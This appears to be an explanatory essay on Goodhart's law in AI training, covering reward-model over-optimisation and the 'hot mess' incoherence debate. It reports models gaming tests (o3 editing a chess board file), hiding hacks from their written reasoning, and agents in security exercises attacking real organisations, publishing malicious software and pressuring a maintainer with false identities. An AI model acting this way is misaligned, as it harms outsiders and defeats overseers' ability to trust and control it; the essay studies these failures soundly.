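More testing helped the company because large amounts of luck were very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Normal distributions are light-tailed. Suppose ability is still normally distributed, but luck is now heavy-tailed and exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)³. The company hires at random from everyone who reaches a minimum score.

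| Minimum score | Average ability, normal luck | Average ability, heavy-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 10.05 | 0.14 |

An ability of 10 occurs about once in 10²³ applicants, while heavy-tailed luck of 10 occurs once in 1,331. Nearly everyone who scores above 10 therefore did so through luck, and their average ability is close to that of all applicants.

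*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two general results about a proxy that is the sum of true value and independent error. As the minimum proxy score required for selection rises, the average true value of what is selected falls back to its level without selection if the error satisfies a condition slightly stronger than heavy-tailedness and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. If the probability of large errors instead falls faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

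The result depends on how the two tails compare. If ability had the same heavy-tailed distribution as luck, the symmetry argument would still apply, and on average half of every high score would come from ability. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) similarly find that the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

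### Can a KL penalty prevent this?

When developers train a language model on a reward model, they commonly penalise KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep the new model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed.

Suppose the reward of the original model's answers exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)³. A new model could behave the same way except that 1% of its answers score above 1,000. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a divergence of 0.15 nats from the original. If instead one answer in 100,000 scores above a million, the average again rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Making the high scores rarer and larger in this way can raise the average reward without limit while the divergence approaches zero. The new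 model is then almost identical to the original, and if true value is light-tailed, it can be only negligibly more useful. With a normally distributed reward, a divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise the average by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

This theorem requires that each action has a definite result and that the reward depends only on the final state. Both are true of a model that adds one token at a time and gets a score for the finished text. The theorem doesn't require error and value to be independent. A more reassuring theorem applies when they are independent and light-tailed and value has no upper limit. In that case, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit.

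The first theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which might still improve true value. Capping the reward would also rule out the catastrophe. They sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with an unusually high score, but the best they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

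Besides light tails, the reassuring theorem assumes that reward errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formalisation without this assumption.

### Over-optimising a reward model

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so these OpenAI researchers replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

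The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the change in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α mainly sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n reaches its peak gain of 1.25 at 6.25 nats, and the gain falls back to zero at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, about 6 nats, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, about 10 nats.

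Larger reward models had a smaller β. Under the best-of-n formula, halving β while α stays the same doubles the peak gain and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gain peaked at almost the same divergence.

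Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to reach over-optimisation. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't improve the gold score reached at a given divergence.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score, because the gold score would then always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal errors, in which the proxy becomes less accurate as optimisation moves the answers away from those it was trained on. Their setup leaves out any gap between the judgements people give and what they want, because it treats the gold model as correct by definition.

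### What later experiments added

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, and found that over-optimisation still occurred. With GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The evidence that quality rises and then falls therefore seems stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

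Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If answers have independent, normally distributed values with standard deviation σ, then

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a given prompt. The first limit is the familiar one on selection with a given divergence. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others, so no method can do better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. Developers should therefore let the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Progress is slow, because doubling the second limit takes roughly the fourth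 power of the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of ln M, and the fits explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxies, ln M without the square root fitted about as well. The result is somewhat surprising, because the theory assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside the data, whereas reward models are meant to generalise to new answers.

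### A geometric account

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how optimising a proxy can help at first and then do harm, even when there is no noise. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible lists of frequencies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction, and maximising the reward means moving as far as possible in that direction within the solid.

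Suppose a cleaning robot's policy is described by two numbers, x rooms cleaned per hour and y pieces of furniture moved per hour. The proxy counts only the rooms cleaned, so its direction is along the x-axis. The owner also dislikes having furniture moved, so the true reward is x − y, a direction 45° away. The robot can clean up to one room an hour without moving anything. Each further room requires moving two pieces of furniture, and the robot can clean at most two rooms an hour in total.

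Training first increases x from 0 to 1, which raises both rewards to 1. It then reaches the edge of what is possible, where the only way to clean more rooms is to move along that edge, adding two units of y for each unit of x. This raises the proxy reward from 1 to 2 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.

Developers can stop training before the true reward falls if they know the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward. As long as the direction of improvement is within 90° − θ of the proxy, it is within 90° of the true reward, so moving that way can't reduce the true reward. Developers stop once the direction is more than 90° − θ from the proxy. In the example, θ is 45°, so the limit is also 45°. The edge is at 63° to the proxy, so training stops at one room.

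Stopping early can forfeit a lot of reward. An owner who likes having furniture moved might have a true reward of x + y, which is also 45° from the proxy. That owner would get 1 from stopping and 4 from continuing. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, early stopping prevented over-optimisation every time but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

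A proxy that can never fail in this way is rarely available. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues showed that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy is safe from this failure only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

### Reward hacking in recent models

Reward hacking means satisfying the checks on a task while violating its intent. Coding agents often earn their reward by passing tests, and a pass-or-fail reward can't have a heavy tail. But it still matters how often a model solves the problem compared with how often it cheats. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt in 1,000 and cheats without detection in one in 100. Ten of every eleven passing attempts are then cheats, so training on the passes mostly strengthens cheating. If the model solves an easier problem in half its attempts and cheats as often as before, only about 2% of passes are cheats.

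*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an unbeatable engine. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it hacked the game's environment in 88% of runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of runs.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini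 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, according to *Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic Cheat Far Less Than Competitors* (InternetUA, 2026).

These rates depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on a different benchmark Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two scored about the same on Gray Swan's test. In one environment built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line to the prompt that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line only reduced the previous version, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, and the model may have taken the line as a hint about what the user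 wanted. But if a model cheats less when it recognises a test, tests will underestimate how often it cheats in normal use.

Detecting the cheating is also difficult. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspectors and language-model judges can be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in programming tasks so that a program can tell when an agent uses one. Meta's HackBench tests the judges on 169 records of AI research agents at work, each typically over a million characters long (Yang, 2026, *Meta AI Launches the HackBench Benchmark*). Half of the records contain no more than one cheating command. Researchers planted the cheating in 128 records, and the other 41 contain real cases. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, located the cheating with an F1 score of 64.9 out of 100, and most scored below 53.

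Goodhart's law can also apply to a measure of cheating. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) of a run in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks became 26% more common overall, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

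In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model's silence about hacking. This looks like the causal mechanism, since mentioning a shortcut is an effect of taking it, and training can suppress the mention without stopping the shortcut. The model need not have been trying to hide anything. The evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any released model.

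### How well does theory predict failure?

Gao and colleagues' forecast for 60,000 answers is the clearest success, because they made it before seeing the results. But they could measure true value at lower levels of optimisation using a gold model, which most real tasks lack. They also warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a proxy. The models they tested were too weak to do this, but an agent that edits the file storing a chessboard seems capable of it.

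The other theories need information that is hard to get in advance. The tail theorems depend on errors that may be too rare to appear in any sample. For example, a test of 16,000 answers will probably miss an error that occurs once in a million. The early-stopping rule needs a limit on how far the proxy's direction can be from the true reward's, and a developer who knew that limit might be able to build a better proxy.

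Manheim and Garrabrant's categories are mostly useful for explaining failures after they happen. Gao and colleagues use the length of an answer to illustrate both the extremal and the causal mechanism. In the extremal case, longer answers may be better only up to a point. In the causal case, length may go with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer. Experiments could separate these explanations, but the categories alone don't determine which applies, or how hard the proxy can be optimised before it fails. None of these theories would have predicted that one current model would cheat in 0.8% of runs and another in 62.8%. The difference probably depends on which loopholes the developers caught in training.

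The comparison between honest successes and undetected errors implies that, if the loopholes stay the same, cheating should make up a larger share of high scores as tasks get harder. The chess result fits this prediction, but a proper test would vary the difficulty while leaving the same loophole open. Developers can estimate the share directly by auditing a sample of the highest-scoring attempts before training on them, although the HackBench results suggest that an audit by current models would miss many cheats.

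## When AI agents fail, do they fail like optimisers?

Training on a faulty measure can leave an agent with the wrong objective or just bad habits, and these should lead to different patterns of failure. Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel to number 12 and fails on ten days. If the robot is an optimiser whose objective is to reach the nearest blue door, it should turn up at the same wrong house every time, whereas a robot that isn't an optimiser may go to number 3 one day and leave the parcel in a hedge the next.

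Consistent failure is weaker evidence of optimisation than it seems, because habits can be consistent too. The CoinRun agent kept missing the coin in the same way, but it may only have had a habit of running right. Inconsistent failure is more informative, because an agent pursuing a single outcome would rarely have a reason to end up somewhere different on each attempt, except in games like poker where being unpredictable helps.

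### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the hot mess theory, which holds that agents tend to behave less coherently as they become more intelligent. Coherence here means how well a single fixed goal explains what an agent does, a looser idea than the consistent preferences of utility theory. People are apparently the cleverest animals, yet their goals conflict, change over time and lead them to sabotage themselves. Sohl-Dickstein argues that language models are rarely pursuing some other clear goal when they misbehave, and that a small change to the prompt or the random seed can change what they do. If more capable systems are like this too, their failures should resemble industrial accidents more than a takeover.

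Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea on 14 people with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Some of them listed 60 entities, including machine-learning models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five people ranked the entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike.

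This was a survey of opinions, and Sohl-Dickstein describes it as a pilot. The raters agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas, including how well one utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermines itself. An ant may do well on the first simply because it does few things. The list of organisations is also a problem, because an organisation that is neither clever nor well coordinated is unlikely to become well known. Among well-known organisations, the two qualities may therefore seem to trade off even if they are unrelated in general.

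An agent could become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. If capability rises from 100 units to 400 while the coherent share falls from a half to a quarter, effectiveness doubles from 50 to 100.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

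Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. The group, which includes Sohl-Dickstein, ran each model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Squared bias is the error of the model's average answer. Variance measures how far the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and it approaches 1 if almost all the error comes from scatter.

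The paper uses several versions of this split, and the one based on the Brier score is the easiest to work out by hand. Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A. Each answer is a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0s for the others, and its error is its squared distance from (1, 0, 0, 0).

| The model's answers | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
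|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model that divides its answers between A and B has an average answer of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The squared distance from this average to the right answer is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the squared distance from each individual answer to the average is also 0.5.

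The table also shows a weakness in the measure. A model that answers B one time in ten makes the same mistake whenever it goes wrong, yet its error-incoherence is 0.9. A model that is never right and spreads its mistakes evenly has an error-incoherence of only 0.33. On a test that an agent can only pass or fail, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A high value therefore doesn't show that an agent's errors differ from one another, which would count against its being an optimiser. On a question with only one tempting wrong answer, the ratio depends only on the rate of error, although Hägele and colleagues write in a blog post about the paper that it separates the type of error from the rate.

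### Longer reasoning, larger models and repeated attempts

The experiments used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. All date from 2025 and are much weaker than current agents.

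The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and took three answers with each set, so some of the variance comes from changes to the prompt. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises as a model reasons for longer or takes more actions. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length of reasoning. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the half with longer reasoning.

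One critic offered a different explanation, which the experiment can't rule out. A short argument may be able to make only one or two of the options look plausible, and it may take a longer one to support the others. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering them.

Another critic called the finding trivial, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes and so more variance. This objection seems weaker, because making every pass-or-fail test harder lowers the pass rate, and error-incoherence falls with it. The finding requires something more, such as a larger share of failures on tests that the model sometimes passes.

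Raising the reasoning budget had a different effect from natural variation in reasoning length. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Length itself may therefore not cause incoherence, and an unusually long answer may instead be a sign that the model is having difficulty.

The effect of model size on incoherence depended on how hard the question was. Among the Qwen3 models, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on general knowledge questions, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models on the hardest questions did not become more incoherent with size. Larger models made fewer errors throughout.

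Combining attempts reliably reduces variance. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging n answers divides the variance by n and leaves the bias unchanged. For the model that divides its answers between A and B, averaging eight answers would cut the variance from 0.5 to 0.06 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.11. Averaging is much less useful to an agent acting in the world, because actions such as deleting a file can't be repeated and averaged.

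### Training networks to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy an optimiser. The task was to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here b is the lowest point, and the matrix A makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. A hand-written program took 4,096 small steps downhill from each of 20,000 starting points. The transformers, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict the program's next step from its current position, with both written as digits. Each transformer then took 2,048 steps by itself, adding each predicted step to its position before predicting the next.

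Larger transformers got closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Safety researchers worry more about the reverse, where a system becomes highly capable before it has the right objective.

The experiment is only weak evidence on that question. The transformers always chose the most probable digit, so they would take the same path from the same starting point. The variance therefore comes from differences between starting points. A transformer that always stopped slightly short of the lowest point, whichever side it came from, could have almost no bias because its errors would cancel out, even though it failed in the same way each time.

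The training data also fitted only the intended objective, because every example showed steps towards the right point. CoinRun's training levels, by contrast, fitted two objectives equally well. A critic added that the smallest transformers had a high bias because they were incapable, not because they were competently pursuing a different objective.

### Are optimisers too rare to expect?

*The Hot Mess of AI* also gives a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that a rule takes it from each state to the next. Among all dynamical systems, those that optimise a fixed loss have measure zero, so a system chosen at random has zero probability of being one, though such systems exist. Hägele and colleagues conclude that AI systems won't act as optimisers unless developers put considerable effort into making them do so.

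The obvious reply is that almost every interesting property has measure zero. This is true of writing grammatical English and of doing arithmetic, yet language models manage both because training is nothing like a random choice. One of the paper's authors accepted this and said it was the point, since developers have to work for every property they want, including pursuit of the right goal. But then the argument can't favour either pattern of failure, and developers already work very hard on agents that can complete long tasks. The author answered that this work reduces total error without particularly pushing the remaining error towards bias or variance.

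Their other, more convincing reason is that random errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. Suppose each of 100 steps pushes an agent off course by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The total deviation then has a standard deviation of 10. If the agent instead halves its existing deviation at every step, the standard deviation stays below 1.2. Flint's definition of an optimising system requires this kind of correction. If variance keeps growing as tasks get longer, then the agents are poor optimisers in Flint's sense, at least with respect to those errors.

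### Does inconsistency make an agent safer?

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagines a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. Nearly all of its error is variance, so its error-incoherence is close to 1, but it makes so few errors that RobertM sees no reason to assume it couldn't pursue a harmful goal. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as extremely coherent.

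A co-author of the paper replied that a model like the imagined one would still be preferable, because any unwanted goal it pursued would probably differ between copies and over time. But high error-incoherence doesn't by itself show that the goals would differ, since a model that pursues the same unwanted goal in one run out of ten also has high error-incoherence.

RobertM also complains that the paper "basically assumes away the possibility of deceptive schemers", systems that behave well until they have a chance to pursue a hidden goal. The author replied that a schemer would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, which would appear as bias. But the bias would appear only if the tests included situations in which the schemer would act. A schemer that behaves perfectly throughout the tests contributes no error of either kind.

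Critics also objected to drawing conclusions about superintelligence from small models. The author replied that trends in error have often held from toy systems to very capable ones, and trusted such measurements more than thought experiments. But the paper's trends with model size go in different directions for easy and hard questions, so it isn't clear which one to extend.

The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence", although the conference abstract still has the old term. One author agreed that the old term had caused confusion, because it could also refer to how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within one attempt are related. The revised blog post describes the results as a piece of evidence that failures may look more like industrial accidents. Its example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted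 by French poetry and causes a meltdown. The post adds that AI systems may still coherently pursue badly chosen goals that developers trained them on, and that reward hacking therefore deserves relatively more attention.

Another criticism is that the measure mixes at least three kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of something it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the relevant information and still choose badly. The critic proposed repeating the information just before the decision and, as a separate test, giving the agent an easy way to ask for more. Any failures that remained after both changes would be due to bad choices. The critic expected lost information to explain most of the effect of length. Researchers have since run a test similar to the first one while investigating a series of failures outside the laboratory.

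### Agents that pursued test tasks into real systems

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security exercises. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

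Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models often wrote that their surroundings were simulated. It later decided it had relied too heavily on these statements. In a new assessment, it found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly.

Claude Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions in its run, most of them spent trying to publish malicious software through a public repository. When one approach failed, it looked for another. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time. The model's mistakes about the evidence were systematic, since nearly all of them favoured continuing.

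Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs because the company's name was nearly identical to the fictional target's. We would expect this consistency from an optimiser with a wrong objective, but the same mistaken belief about the target in every run explains it equally well.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and turning off some safeguards. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person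 refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI attributes the conduct partly to the agents' persistence with a hard task. Mistakes in some prompts also led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the exercise within its limits, but some agents crossed those limits even when they had the instructions they needed. Similar behaviour in several runs may partly reflect copying, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left.

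### Which pattern do the incidents fit?

Within a single run, these agents behaved much like optimisers. They kept pursuing the same goal and found new means when the old ones failed, unlike agents acting from simple habit. That goal was the one their operators had set. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and AISI concludes that the agents were trying to solve the exercise. If their objective was wrong, it was because it gave too little weight to avoiding harm to outsiders.

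Replays of the incidents complicate this account. Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run from points near harmful actions and added a message restricting the model to the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, 55% of the time after one further turn, and 40% after three. An optimiser whose objective included respecting those limits would be equally likely to stop however recently the message had appeared. The result fits the critic's idea that agents lose track of earlier information, and Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity gives it a kind of momentum.

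Some of the agents were also willing to stop. An internal research model had attacked outside systems after its target shut down. When Anthropic replayed that moment with an option to end the task without penalty, the model took the option within four turns every time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running. These models' objective may have been closer to finishing the exercise in some acceptable way than to solving it no matter what.

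The models also responded differently to evidence. Opus 4.7 usually recognised that its target was a real company, and further proof of this did not change its behaviour, but signs that it lacked permission did. In replays, it acted against the real system 69% of the time with the original evidence, 23% after a notice forbidding access, and never after an explicit instruction from the operator. Mythos 5 stopped using its original route when told unambiguously that the system was real, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

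Anthropic tested the effect of weaker evidence by replaying the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, with added signs that the system was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went beyond its test environment in about 45% of replays with or without them. So recognising that an action might do real harm was not enough to stop the model from taking it.

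Chance also affected the outcomes. The internal research model ended its attack after recognising the name of a real company. But when Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time, so the original result may have been lucky.

These rates also show why error-incoherence is a poor measure here. In Anthropic's simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. If every run had the same chance of harm and was scored pass or fail, their error-incoherence would be 0.18 and 0.67 respectively. The newer model's failures would seem much less like an optimiser's, but only because it failed less often. The rates are also uncertain, because the simulation software actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the models that took harmful actions had often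 correctly concluded that the situation was simulated.

Training seems to affect how readily a model acts this way. Anthropic tested eight released models in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of them carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more willing to hack its rewards did so in 38% of runs. This supports Hägele and colleagues' advice to pay more attention to reward hacking. It also suggests that a model can learn from badly designed tasks to keep pursuing later tasks past their limits.

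But these incidents are a biased sample of failures. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only these four this serious. An agent that gets confused and drifts from its task rarely breaks into a company, so a search for serious incidents will mostly find persistent agents. Multiple-choice questions have the opposite limitation, because they give a model little chance to pursue anything for long.

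### How long agents stay on a task

These cases ran much longer than the earlier experiments. Hägele and colleagues stopped each software task after an hour or 250 messages. In Anthropic's incidents, a single agent worked for 10 to 34 hours, and the transcripts of Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and the internal research model each contain about 1,300 to 2,100 actions. If errors simply accumulated at random, we would expect the agents to have drifted from their tasks long before the runs ended.

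The agents in Anthropic's four accounts stayed on their tasks, but none of them solved its exercise. In the Mythos 5 run, how often the model acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems changed as it worked. Anthropic measured this by interrupting copies of the run at many points and asking the model about it. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the malicious software, the figure was close to zero. The figure rose again to about 40% after the software running the model condensed the record of its earlier work for the second time, when the model was already preparing another malicious package.
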